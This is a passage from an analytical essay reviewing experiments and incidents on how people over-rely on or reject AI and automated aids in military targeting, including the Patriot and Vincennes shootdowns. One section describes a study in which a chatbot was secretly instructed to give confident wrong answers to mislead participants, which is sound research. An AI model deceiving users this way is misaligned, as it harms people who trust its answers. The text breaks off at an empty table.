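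Each participant did this 12 times. The robot disagreed half the time, regardless of who was right. It had introduced itself as fallible and said that the final decision was the participant's. To make participants take the task seriously, the experimenters showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to the deaths of innocent people, so that participants would not see never firing as the safe choice.

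| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 135 undergraduates | 423 US adults online |
| **Changed their identification when the robot disagreed** | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| **Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed** | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| **First answers that were correct** | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| **Correct after the robot disagreed** | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the half of the trials in which the robot disagreed, accuracy fell by about 18 points among the students and 24 among the online adults. Over all 12 trials, the loss would be roughly half as large, because people almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their minds 65.1% of the time with a machine that showed its answers in a text box, compared with 67.9% with a talking humanoid.

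Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong propensity to overtrust unreliable AI, and suggest that participants might have inferred from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty. That would have been difficult in 12 trials. If a person is right 72% of the time and an aid is independently right 80% of the time, they will agree on about 63% of cases, or between seven and eight out of 12 on average. In about a quarter of 12-trial sets, they would agree six times or fewer by chance. A participant who saw the robot agree six times therefore had little reason to conclude that it was guessing.

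The participants also had no way to check the robot's advice. Nobody told them how accurate it was or whether their earlier answers had been right, and the photograph no longer showed the symbol. They had only their own memory to go on, and they didn't trust it much. Those who gave way had started out about 50% confident, compared with about 66% for those who held firm. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and following it would have been sensible if they had been right. The experiments are better evidence that people overrate an unknown machine at the outset than that they ignore contrary evidence.

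Participants were also more reluctant to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that people resist bad advice more when it would lead them to kill. This bias would make some mistaken strikes less likely, but it would leave a crew more vulnerable when an aid mislabels a missile as harmless.

The student sample limits only the first experiment, since the online group was older, averaging 42, and changed its answers more often. A greater limitation is that neither group had military training. Holbrook and his co-authors acknowledge that the task bore no resemblance to real target identification. It also wasn't particularly stressful. A trained analyst has procedures, colleagues and other sources to consult, so the 58% and 67% figures are not estimates of how often soldiers would change their minds. Experiments on military personnel, including cadets at West Point, are a better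 guide.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Operators who use general chatbots face the same problem, but a chatbot also gives reasons for its answer. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a University of Pennsylvania preprint, using seven reasoning puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the first of three experiments, 359 people worked either alone or with a chatbot they could choose to consult. Hidden instructions made the GPT-4o chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short, confident explanation.

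People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access to a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They opened the chatbot for slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

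The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give on these puzzles, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points, is a better measure of the harm it did.

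Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender" and consider it broader than automation bias because the person stops reasoning altogether. But they measured answers, confidence and whether people opened the chatbot, not what people were thinking. Their data therefore can't distinguish someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing from someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

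Their second experiment, with 485 people, tested the effect of a time limit. Half had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had as long as they liked. Among those who consulted the chatbot, the share who followed its wrong answers was similar with the limit (72.3%) and without it (74.6%). The limit reduced the share of puzzles people solved with the chatbot available from 51.9% to 38.9%, partly because the researchers counted an expired timer as a wrong answer.

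In an analysis that pooled all three experiments, people with a time limit rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in 6% of cases, about 12 points fewer than without the limit. In another 14%, about 8 points more than without the limit, they rejected the wrong answer but failed to find the right one. The time limit seems to have hurt people's ability to replace bad advice more than their willingness to reject it. This may matter less to an air-defence officer, who can reject a "missile" label by holding fire, than to a platoon leader, who must find another route after rejecting the suggested one.

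In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants received a small payment for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Because they received the money and the feedback together, the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Soldiers already have strong reasons to be right, but they rarely get such quick feedback in the field.

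Wrong advice can also make people less willing to admit uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when participants had a financial incentive to be accurate. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI was almost always wrong, and nobody has tested whether the effect is as large with an aid that is usually right. For a crew identifying aircraft, "unknown" is often the correct answer and can prompt them to keep looking before they fire.

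### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The first was a British Tornado. The second, less than two weeks later on 2 April, was a US Navy F/A-18 flying over Iraq, whose pilot was killed. The system had misidentified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The official inquiries found faults that had little to do with how the crews weighed the evidence. The RAF board of inquiry thought the missile criteria were too broad. They covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a descending jet could meet them. If few or no such missiles were likely to come from Iraq, the low base rate would make most alerts of this kind false, even if the software seldom misclassified an aircraft.

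The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report. It described the system's operating protocol as largely automatic and said that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, in which people could not keep up, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while 60 Patriot units were deployed. The board noted that with millions of possible encounters between aircraft and Patriot units, even a very improbable failure could lead to the shootdown of a friendly aircraft.

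The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were not complacent in the way Skitka's students were. The war was only days old, so they had not seen a long run of correct wartime alerts. They had learned to trust the system in training rather than through experience. There is also little sign that they overlooked clear evidence against the missile label, since the unanswered IFF query was consistent with it and they had no wider air picture to check it against. An unbiased crew with the same display, training and information might well have fired too.

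Bias may still have contributed, since a crew less ready to accept the symbol might have waited long enough for the software to correct itself. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. Most of the responsibility for the loss of the Tornado seems to lie with the classification criteria, the missing communications, the failed IFF and the training. The crew's own judgement seems to account for a smaller share, which can't be proven. Responsibility for the loss of the F/A-18 is harder to assign, because the Defense Science Board's public summary assesses the system as a whole rather than each crew's decisions.

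The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training. More control would have helped the crew that fired on the Tornado only if they had also had better information.

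## Why operators reject right advice

The people in Skitka's and Holbrook's experiments deferred to machines too readily. Other experiments on students and online volunteers found that people refused to use an algorithm that clearly outperformed them. People may refuse for several reasons, some of which can be good. They may have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or think they are better at the task. They may also object to a machine having any part in killing, or doubt that it can account for what is unusual about the case in front of them.

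### After a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, people predicted how well former business students had done, using data such as test scores and work experience, and a statistical model made predictions from the same data. One group watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true result each time. A second group made 15 predictions themselves and learned how they had done, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's accuracy or their own on the next ten predictions.

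The model was always more accurate than people, whose errors were 15–29% larger in the student task and 90–97% larger in a task about airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that compared the groups, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This held even for people who had seen both the model and a human perform, although 83% of them had seen the model do better. Seeing a human make larger mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to choose the human.

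Some of this loss of confidence was justified. In the first study, people with no experience of the task guessed that the model would come within five percentiles of a student's true ranking 47% of the time. The payouts imply that it did so about 18% of the time. People who had watched only the model came much closer, guessing 28%, but they still overestimated themselves, guessing 33% when participants managed about 14%. People who had seen both the model's performance and their own rated the model slightly higher than themselves, at 37% against 32%, but were still among those least likely to bet on it.

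The effect had limits. In the largest study, among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to make perfect predictions, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not. People may also object to algorithms for reasons other than accuracy. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly.

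Operators of a military aid may see it make many mistakes even when it is useful. Most alerts from the vehicle-detection software in the earlier example are false, and an analyst would hardly notice the many harmless vehicles it correctly ignores. However, a mistake in the field may mean that conditions have changed, whereas in these studies the task and the model stayed the same.

### When people prefer the algorithm

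In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite tendency. In their experiments, members of the public followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimating a number from a picture and forecasting the popularity of songs.

The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Dietvorst's participants also had more confidence in the model than in the human until they saw the model perform. The measures differed too, because Dietvorst and colleagues made participants stake their pay on one source, whereas people can follow advice to varying degrees.

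Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than an outside adviser's. Professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a similar 1986 finding by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen that people who knew more about a subject relied less on an algorithm and did worse.

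A trained operator meets most of the conditions for aversion because she knows the task, compares the aid with her own judgement and has seen it fail. A recruit using an unfamiliar system meets few of them and may behave more like the people who deferred to Holbrook's robot. The same soldier could therefore rely on an aid too much at first and too little later, though none of these studies followed people long enough to show this.

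### Confident players and an AI adviser

The US Army Research Laboratory and the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied self-confidence more directly. In *I can do better than your AI*, Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019) had people play an online game similar to the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which players choose each round whether to cooperate with the others or act against them. An AI recommended a choice in each round, but players had to call up the advice themselves. The researchers varied how often the AI was wrong, whether it gave reasons, and whether players had to enter information by hand. They asked players how familiar they were with the game and separately measured how good they were at it.

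According to the U.S. Army's *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019), people playing a game went against an AI's advice in two-thirds of their decisions, however many errors it made. Those who claimed the most familiarity with the game used the AI least, even when the researchers controlled for its accuracy, and did significantly worse than players who claimed less. When the AI explained its advice, these confident players followed it no more often and became less aware of what was happening in the game. The least competent players were the most likely to say afterwards that they trusted the AI, although they tended to ignore its advice.

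The "flawless advice" in the headline describes only some versions of the AI. The two-thirds figure also needs careful interpretation. Each round had two options, so a player who ignored the AI and chose at random would go against it half the time. Many players were therefore probably following a strategy of their own. Others may never have opened the advice, and so would not have rejected it.

The experiment also does not prove that overconfidence led players to skip the advice. The researchers could not assign familiarity at random, and careless people might both overrate themselves and skip the advice. The players had accepted an online invitation and were not soldiers doing their own jobs. The result fits the findings on professional forecasters, but it gives no estimate of how often a trained crew would ignore a good aid.

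### Moral objections and unusual cases

Someone may accept that a system is accurate and still object to its part in killing. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the US Army and Navy war colleges. Each read nine descriptions of an imaginary military technology that used AI and rated their trust in working with it from 1 to 5. Features such as its purpose, precision and human supervision varied at random between descriptions. Trust fell sharply when the technology carried out lethal operations autonomously. It was higher when the technology was precise, limited civilian casualties and complied with international law. In a companion survey, nearly 500 officer cadets were more trusting and more willing to accept inaccuracy, particularly if the technology contributed most to the mission's success.

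One officer wanted accuracy above 95% from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". Demanding stronger evidence in this way need not be a bias. If a wrong attack is worse when nobody is accountable for it, the threshold for attacking should be higher. The survey's sharpest result also concerns weapons that act alone, not decision aids, whose users can be held accountable for an attack. Moral discomfort should make people more likely to reject recommendations to attack, but it gives them no reason to reject a "civilian" label.

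People also doubt that an algorithm can consider the particulars of a case. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research showing that people prefer not to use algorithms for medical decisions and hesitate to use them for tasks that seem subjective. In the 2015 studies, participants thought humans were better than the model at treating each student individually, but they saw no such advantage when the task was to rank US states by airline passengers.

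This doubt is sound when the operator knows something the software does not. An analyst who has just learned that a friendly militia is driving captured enemy lorries should override a "hostile" label on those lorries. A general feeling that the case is special, without a specific fact that the software lacks, is a weaker reason. In 2000, Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour, and found that algorithms outperformed people by 10% on average and were much more often better than worse.

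### Ground troops and drones

One survey seems to show that American troops distrust machines when their own lives are at risk. In 2014 and early 2015, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider questioned about 450 US personnel, some who directed air strikes from the ground and others who supplied target information. When the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high, almost 90% preferred crewed aircraft to armed drones. In interviews, controllers said they would rather have one crewed A-10 attack aircraft than ten flown remotely.

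A human crew flew each of these drones remotely and talked to the controller by voice, so the drones were not decision aids, and respondents were choosing between two sets of people. The survey is therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion, though it may show that soldiers distrust people who are far from the danger. Macdonald and Schneider (2018) also say in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* that they wanted to explain the preference, not to establish whether it was correct.

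There was at least one good reason to prefer a pilot overhead to a drone. A drone crew saw the battlefield through a camera with a narrow field of view, often called a "soda straw", while a pilot could take in more of the surroundings. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, describes the narrow view as a particular problem when aircraft support troops in a confused fight.

Drones also had advantages. *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018), written by a group of officers that includes several drone pilots, points out that the Hellfire missile has a small warhead, which suits targets close to friendly troops. It reports that in Sirte, Libya, more than 70% of Reaper strikes were "danger-close", meaning close enough to put friendly forces at significant risk. Ground commanders have to approve such strikes explicitly, so the commanders there were willing to use drones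 in the situation that had worried the survey's respondents. But the battle took place after the survey, and by then both the drones and their crews' training had improved.

The friendly-fire record does not show that drones were safer for friendly troops than crewed aircraft. Askonas and Howard (2018), in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, count one documented case of a drone hitting US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, against dozens involving crewed aircraft. They concede that the comparison is inexact because there were more crewed aircraft. Anderson and colleagues put the drones' share of strikes in the region at about 7% in 2015. If drones had made that share of strikes throughout and had been just as dangerous to friendly troops, there would have been about two drone incidents for every 24 involving crewed aircraft. One incident is too close to two to show a difference, and the expected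 number would be even lower if drones made a smaller share of strikes earlier in those wars, as they probably did.

Critics also blamed unfamiliarity, since drones were involved in only 20% of the strikes the average respondent had controlled. Macdonald and Schneider found that people with more drone experience were slightly more favourable to drones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their sample cannot show whether unfamiliarity was to blame, because they found respondents through other respondents and did not record who had served in special operations, where drone experience was concentrated.

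The preference was probably part bias and part sound judgement. A narrow camera view is a fair reason to want a pilot overhead in a close fight, but it hardly explains choosing one A-10 with a pilot aboard over ten flown remotely. Some controllers apparently wanted a pilot who shared their danger, whether or not that made the strike more accurate.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military jets also used. The ship's captain decided to fire on the aircraft about seven minutes after his crew detected it.

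Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's claim that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian conflicts with the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the findings that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this still required human judgement. Aegis had collected accurate data on the airliner, but what the crew believed about the aircraft did not match the data.

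| | What the data showed | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| **Altitude** | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet when the ship fired | Descending rapidly towards the ship |
| **Speed** | 400–475 mph | The speed of a fighter jet |
| **IFF reply** | Mode III, which does not rule out a military aircraft, and a brief Mode II reply | A Mode II code used by Iranian F-14 fighters |
| **Route** | Inside the civilian air corridor, a few miles off its centre line | Leaving its route to attack |

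The speeds come from two Los Angeles Times reports from the time, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* and *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Crowe's first public statements had repeated much of the crew's mistaken account, including the dive.

The airliner's F-14 label began with an operator relying too much on an instrument. The operator, who was interrogating the aircraft's IFF transponder, had set the equipment's range to the airfield, and the setting did not follow the airliner as it moved. The Mode II reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, carried further than usual by atmospheric conditions. The ship's main radar system never picked up that reply, but the operator still announced an F-14. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the combat information centre disputed the label.

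In the last minute or so, a sailor began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed this on as fact. He could have checked it at a glance on his own console, but said later that he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Captain Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screen he was watching could not show altitude in real time. He had already declined to fire at 20 miles because he lacked electronic evidence of a threat. When the aircraft came within ten miles, he had less than a minute to decide.

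The investigators consulted a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested that stress, fatigue and what they called "scenario fulfillment" had contributed. A person convinced that an attack is under way may misperceive contrary data as fitting that belief. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and the airliner did not answer repeated warnings.

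That expectation was not itself a bias, since good intelligence should raise the estimated base rate of attacks. But it also seems to have changed how the crew read the display. They then treated the false descent as new evidence of an attack, so in effect they counted the same warning twice.

The crew's expectation of an attack explains their two errors better than algorithm aversion does, because each error made the airliner look more like an attacking F-14. Algorithm aversion would mean that they saw correct output and gave it too little weight because it came from a machine. The air-defence officer comes closest, since he relied on his colleagues' reports over a display, but he didn't consult the display and then reject it. The same team had also readily accepted a doubtful IFF reply from another piece of equipment, which a general distrust of machines would have led them to question.

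This explanation is still partly guesswork. The two specialists arrived after the formal hearings had closed, and they said only that scenario fulfillment could apply. In hindsight, it is easy to explain almost any misreading by what the person expected to see.

It is also uncertain whether knowing the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. His opinion deserves some caution, since he was defending the captain's decision and blamed Iran for most of what happened. But a crew that knew the aircraft was climbing would still have faced one that was labelled an F-14, had not answered warnings and was heading straight for the ship.

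## What experiments on military personnel have found

Few experiments on reliance have used military personnel, and their results seem to conflict. US Army cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians of about the same age. Israeli personnel were less willing to approve strikes when the information came from software than from intelligence officers. Australian trainee officers made much the same decisions with or without AI labels on the screen. None of these studies found strong automation bias, but they measured different things, and some of their headline figures are easy to misread.

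### The civilian comparison group

Horowitz and Kahn designed the task that the West Point study later reused. They gave it to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Russia and China. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

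In most rounds, a supposed team member then offered its own identification. The experimenters described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether its advice was right. Participants could keep their first answer or switch.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the advice came from an AI, their model predicted that people with the lowest score would switch 20% of the time, those with a moderate score 25%, and those with the highest score 16%. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. On this view, novices are wary of AI, people who know a little about it rely on it too much, and experts come closer to relying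 on it the right amount.

The data support the rise in this curve better than the fall. The model predicts 16% only at a score of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above about 0.9, where it predicts about 19%, almost the same as for complete novices. The predicted curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, and three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. The unadjusted averages peak earlier, at around 0.2. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the survey has little data on experts.

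Switching can also be a good use of the aid, when it replaces a wrong answer with a right one. According to an appendix to the paper, among people who had done badly during practice, the share of AI-prompted switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Those who knew more about AI therefore seem to have been better at choosing when to switch, which is closer to calibration than a change in how often they switched.

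People who were good at the task relied less on the aid. Those who got every practice round right switched their answers about 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. This matters for the West Point study because the cadets were much better at the task than the civilians.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They had emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, offering a very small amount of course credit, and 45% completed the survey. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

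Kahn and colleagues looked for bias in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it. They counted switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice as automation bias. Cadets did this in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). The researchers then ran a regression on only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Rates of what they call algorithm aversion were almost identical, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians.

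Cadets also paid attention to what the experimenters told them about the adviser's testing. They switched 8.5% of the time when told it was extensively tested and 4.6% when told it was still in testing, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. Civilians in the comparison group switched at almost the same rate for advisers described as well tested (11.7%) as for the others (11.4%). The cadets were right to use the description, since it was the only information anyone had about the adviser's reliability, although the experimenters had made tested and untested advisers equally accurate.

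Cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the civilians but had a lower opinion of its accuracy. Civilians who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed led by 7 points. Yet the groups' overall scores on the trust questionnaire were nearly the same, at 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for civilians on a scale from 0 to 1. The trust scores alone would not have predicted that one group would follow wrong advice half as often as the other.

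### Which rounds the study counted

The adjusted rates are about twice the unadjusted ones, mainly because they leave out the rounds in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The 236 cadets played five easy rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so about 524 rounds should have had AI advice of some kind. The same calculation for the 702 civilians gives 1,560. These figures are close to the 516 and 1,592 rounds in the study, which suggests that it divided the number of errors by all the easy rounds with AI advice.

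| Rounds counted | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All easy rounds with AI advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Only those with wrong advice, assuming half | 20 of 258 (7.8%) | 143 of 796 (18.0%) |
| Only those in which the first answer was also right, assuming practice accuracy | 20 of 199 (10%) | 143 of 414 (35%) |

The rates in the second row are close to the adjusted rates, even though they are not adjusted for age, attitudes or skill. The third row is the fairest count of how often people gave up a right answer for a wrong one, because someone whose first answer is already wrong cannot be misled by an AI that agrees with it. It is only a rough estimate, since participants had no time limit in practice and may have been less accurate in the real rounds. But on any of these counts, the civilians followed wrong advice at least twice as often as the cadets.

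The aversion figures have a more serious problem. If correct advice appeared in half of the 516 rounds, cadets saw it about 258 times, and the study recorded them as rejecting it 229 times, or 89% of the time. But cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, so their first answers should have conflicted with correct advice in only about 60 rounds. The study therefore almost certainly counted as aversion many rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer and the cadet kept it. The civilian figure has the same flaw.

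The study therefore doesn't show that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, or that cadets and civilians were equally averse. A proper measure of aversion would be how often people kept their first answer when it was wrong and the AI's was right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a narrower version of this problem, which is that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the adviser.

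### Were the cadets less biased or just better at the task?

The civilians got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options. When two independent sources disagree about a choice between two equally likely answers, the best policy is to follow the more accurate one. Suppose a civilian and a cadet both think the AI is right 70% of the time. The civilian, who is right 52% of the time, should switch whenever the AI disagrees with her, while the cadet, who is right 77% of the time, should keep his own answer. The civilian will follow more wrong advice, even though neither of them is biased.

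Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the gap between the groups remained. However, a score out of five is a crude measure of skill. A simple calculation from the spread of the scores suggests that about three-quarters of the variation among civilians was due to luck. Adjusting for such a noisy score removes only part of the difference in skill, and the rest appears in the regression as an effect of being at West Point. Practice scores had no significant effect in this regression, but they did in the survey of 9,000 people, which had far more data.

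Some of the civilians may not have been trying hard. Anyone who clicked through the survey at random would have got about half of the practice rounds right and then switched some answers by chance, and the study would have recorded some of those switches as automation bias. The cadets may have had more reason to try, because they were doing the survey for a course and the task was close to their future profession.

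The timing of the surveys is another possible explanation. The civilians took theirs in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had spread and many people had seen AI make confident mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the timing shouldn't matter because the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. The first reason explains why people should be equally good at the task in both years, but not why they should trust an AI's advice equally. The cadets' doubts about AI's accuracy could have come from West Point or from three more years of using AI. The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries, and 57% were women, compared with 28% of the cadets.

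Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference, although they say they cannot prove it. Their regression gives this little support, since background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The civilian curve doesn't clearly support it either. The cadets' average background score, on a slightly different version of the index, was 0.41, which is well past the curve's peak in the unadjusted averages but almost exactly at its peak in the regression. Selection could also explain the difference, since careful people may be more likely to get into West Point.

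The study is still fairly good evidence that these cadets were harder to mislead than these civilians. Repeating it with American students in the same year, matched on skill at the task, would show how much of the gap is related to the military.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, complains that legal and ethical writing on targeting software often assumes, without evidence, that people will rubber-stamp the software's recommendations. He tested this assumption with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They built a close replica of a real targeting decision-support system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, a much larger and more experienced group than the cadets.

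The experiments compared advice from software with advice from people. They were part of a wider project, which the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes as a comparison of AI with traditional, intelligence-based targeting. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. The study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls the findings strong evidence of algorithm aversion and says that explanations also led participants to evaluate the software's recommendations more thoughtfully.

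Participants could appear to distrust the software more as the stakes rose even if their trust in it stayed the same, because they may require more confidence before approving a strike that endangers more bystanders. Suppose they think an officer's identification is right 90% of the time and the software's 80%. If they require 70% confidence when few bystanders are at risk, they will approve strikes based on either identification. If they require 85% when many are at risk, they will approve only the strike based on the officer's.

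Whether this difference in trust is a bias depends on how accurate the two sources are. A participant who had worked with targeting software and seen it fail might have had good reason to prefer an officer. An officer can also explain how he knows a building is a command post, whereas software that gives only a recommendation cannot.

The effect of detail fits this last explanation. Participants who objected on principle to a machine choosing targets should have kept objecting after they saw its reasons. Since the gap closed, many participants probably objected more to the lack of information than to the machine. The West Point result also fits this explanation, since the experimenters described AI and human advisers in identical words and the cadets treated them alike.

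Explanations could have closed the gap by helping participants tell good recommendations from bad ones, or by making all recommendations more persuasive, which would not improve their decisions. To find out which, experimenters have to include recommendations they know to be wrong and check whether explanations make people reject more of them. Participants should approve the software's strikes as often as an officer's only if the software is as accurate as the officer.

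The claim that there was no automation bias has a similar limit. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found that people deferred less to the software than to officers, but people can defer too much to both. In a hypothetical case where only 60% of the strikes proposed by each were justified, participants might approve 90% of the officers' strikes and 80% of the software's. The comparison would show aversion to the software even though participants approved too many of its strikes. Shereshevsky urges caution about the findings because they come from a single study with clear limitations.

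### Labels on a gunner's screen

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers in Australia tested 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remotely controlled weapon. They watched 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger approached or walked past the team. They could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking a mouse, but their orders required positive identification of hostile intent before they opened fire.

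The stranger carried a rifle or a camera in one series of clips and a gun or a phone in the other. Some clips had no labels. In others, boxes and labels like those of the object-recognition system Athena AI marked what was on the screen. Some of these labels were right and some were wrong. The trainees learned before starting that the labels could be wrong.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on how often trainees made the correct decision. Dobos and colleagues conclude that trainees relied on their own eyes and gave the labels little weight. They point out that both optimists and pessimists about military AI assume soldiers will take notice of it, and that this assumption may be wrong.

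The trainees were not very accurate on their own, however. Dobos and colleagues publish their model's estimates without converting them into percentages. If it is an ordinary logit model, as its format suggests, the estimates for the clearer clips in the first series imply that trainees were right about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% when the stranger had a camera. That would mean they shot most of the people with cameras. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes, so the ease of the task does not explain why the labels failed to help. In the second series, by contrast, trainees were right about 95% of the time in the clearer clips, which left correct labels little room to help.

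The sample was also too small to rule out a useful effect. In the clearer clips of the first series, the estimated effect of correct labels was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.21. If trainees decide correctly 50% of the time on average, the true rate with a correct label could plausibly be between about 40% and 60%. The experiment therefore rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one. Dobos and colleagues acknowledge that such tools may influence decisions in other settings, but their statement that the labels had "no real impact" is stronger than this evidence supports.

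Ignoring the labels may also have been sensible. As many scenarios had wrong labels as right ones, so a trainee who followed every label would have gained nothing overall. The trainees did not know this proportion, but they had a warning and a video to look at. Their behaviour could be called algorithm aversion only if they had ignored labels that they had good reason to believe.

### What senior officers say they trust

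Lushenko's survey at the US war colleges was a conjoint experiment, in which officers rated their trust in imaginary AI technologies whose features he varied at random. According to his account for the Modern War Institute, the officers gave more than 800 ratings. He describes them as a convenience sample that doesn't represent the US military.

Lushenko's journal article *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) appears to use the same survey, but presents it as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, while his earlier account is about working with AI on the battlefield. He argues that officers' attitudes probably carry over between the two settings. That is plausible for broad preferences, such as wanting human supervision, but less clear for choices that depend on time and advice, because a general deciding whether to use force has days and a staff, while a gunner may have seconds.

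The officers in Lushenko's survey received no advice from a machine, so they had no chance to defer to it. The results therefore can't contradict the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically, though Lushenko says they do. He defines trust as a decision to use a technology in the expectation that it will perform reliably, but he measured a stated rating, which may not match how far an officer would rely on the technology in use. The survey is still useful for finding out what officers want from AI before it arrives.

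### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
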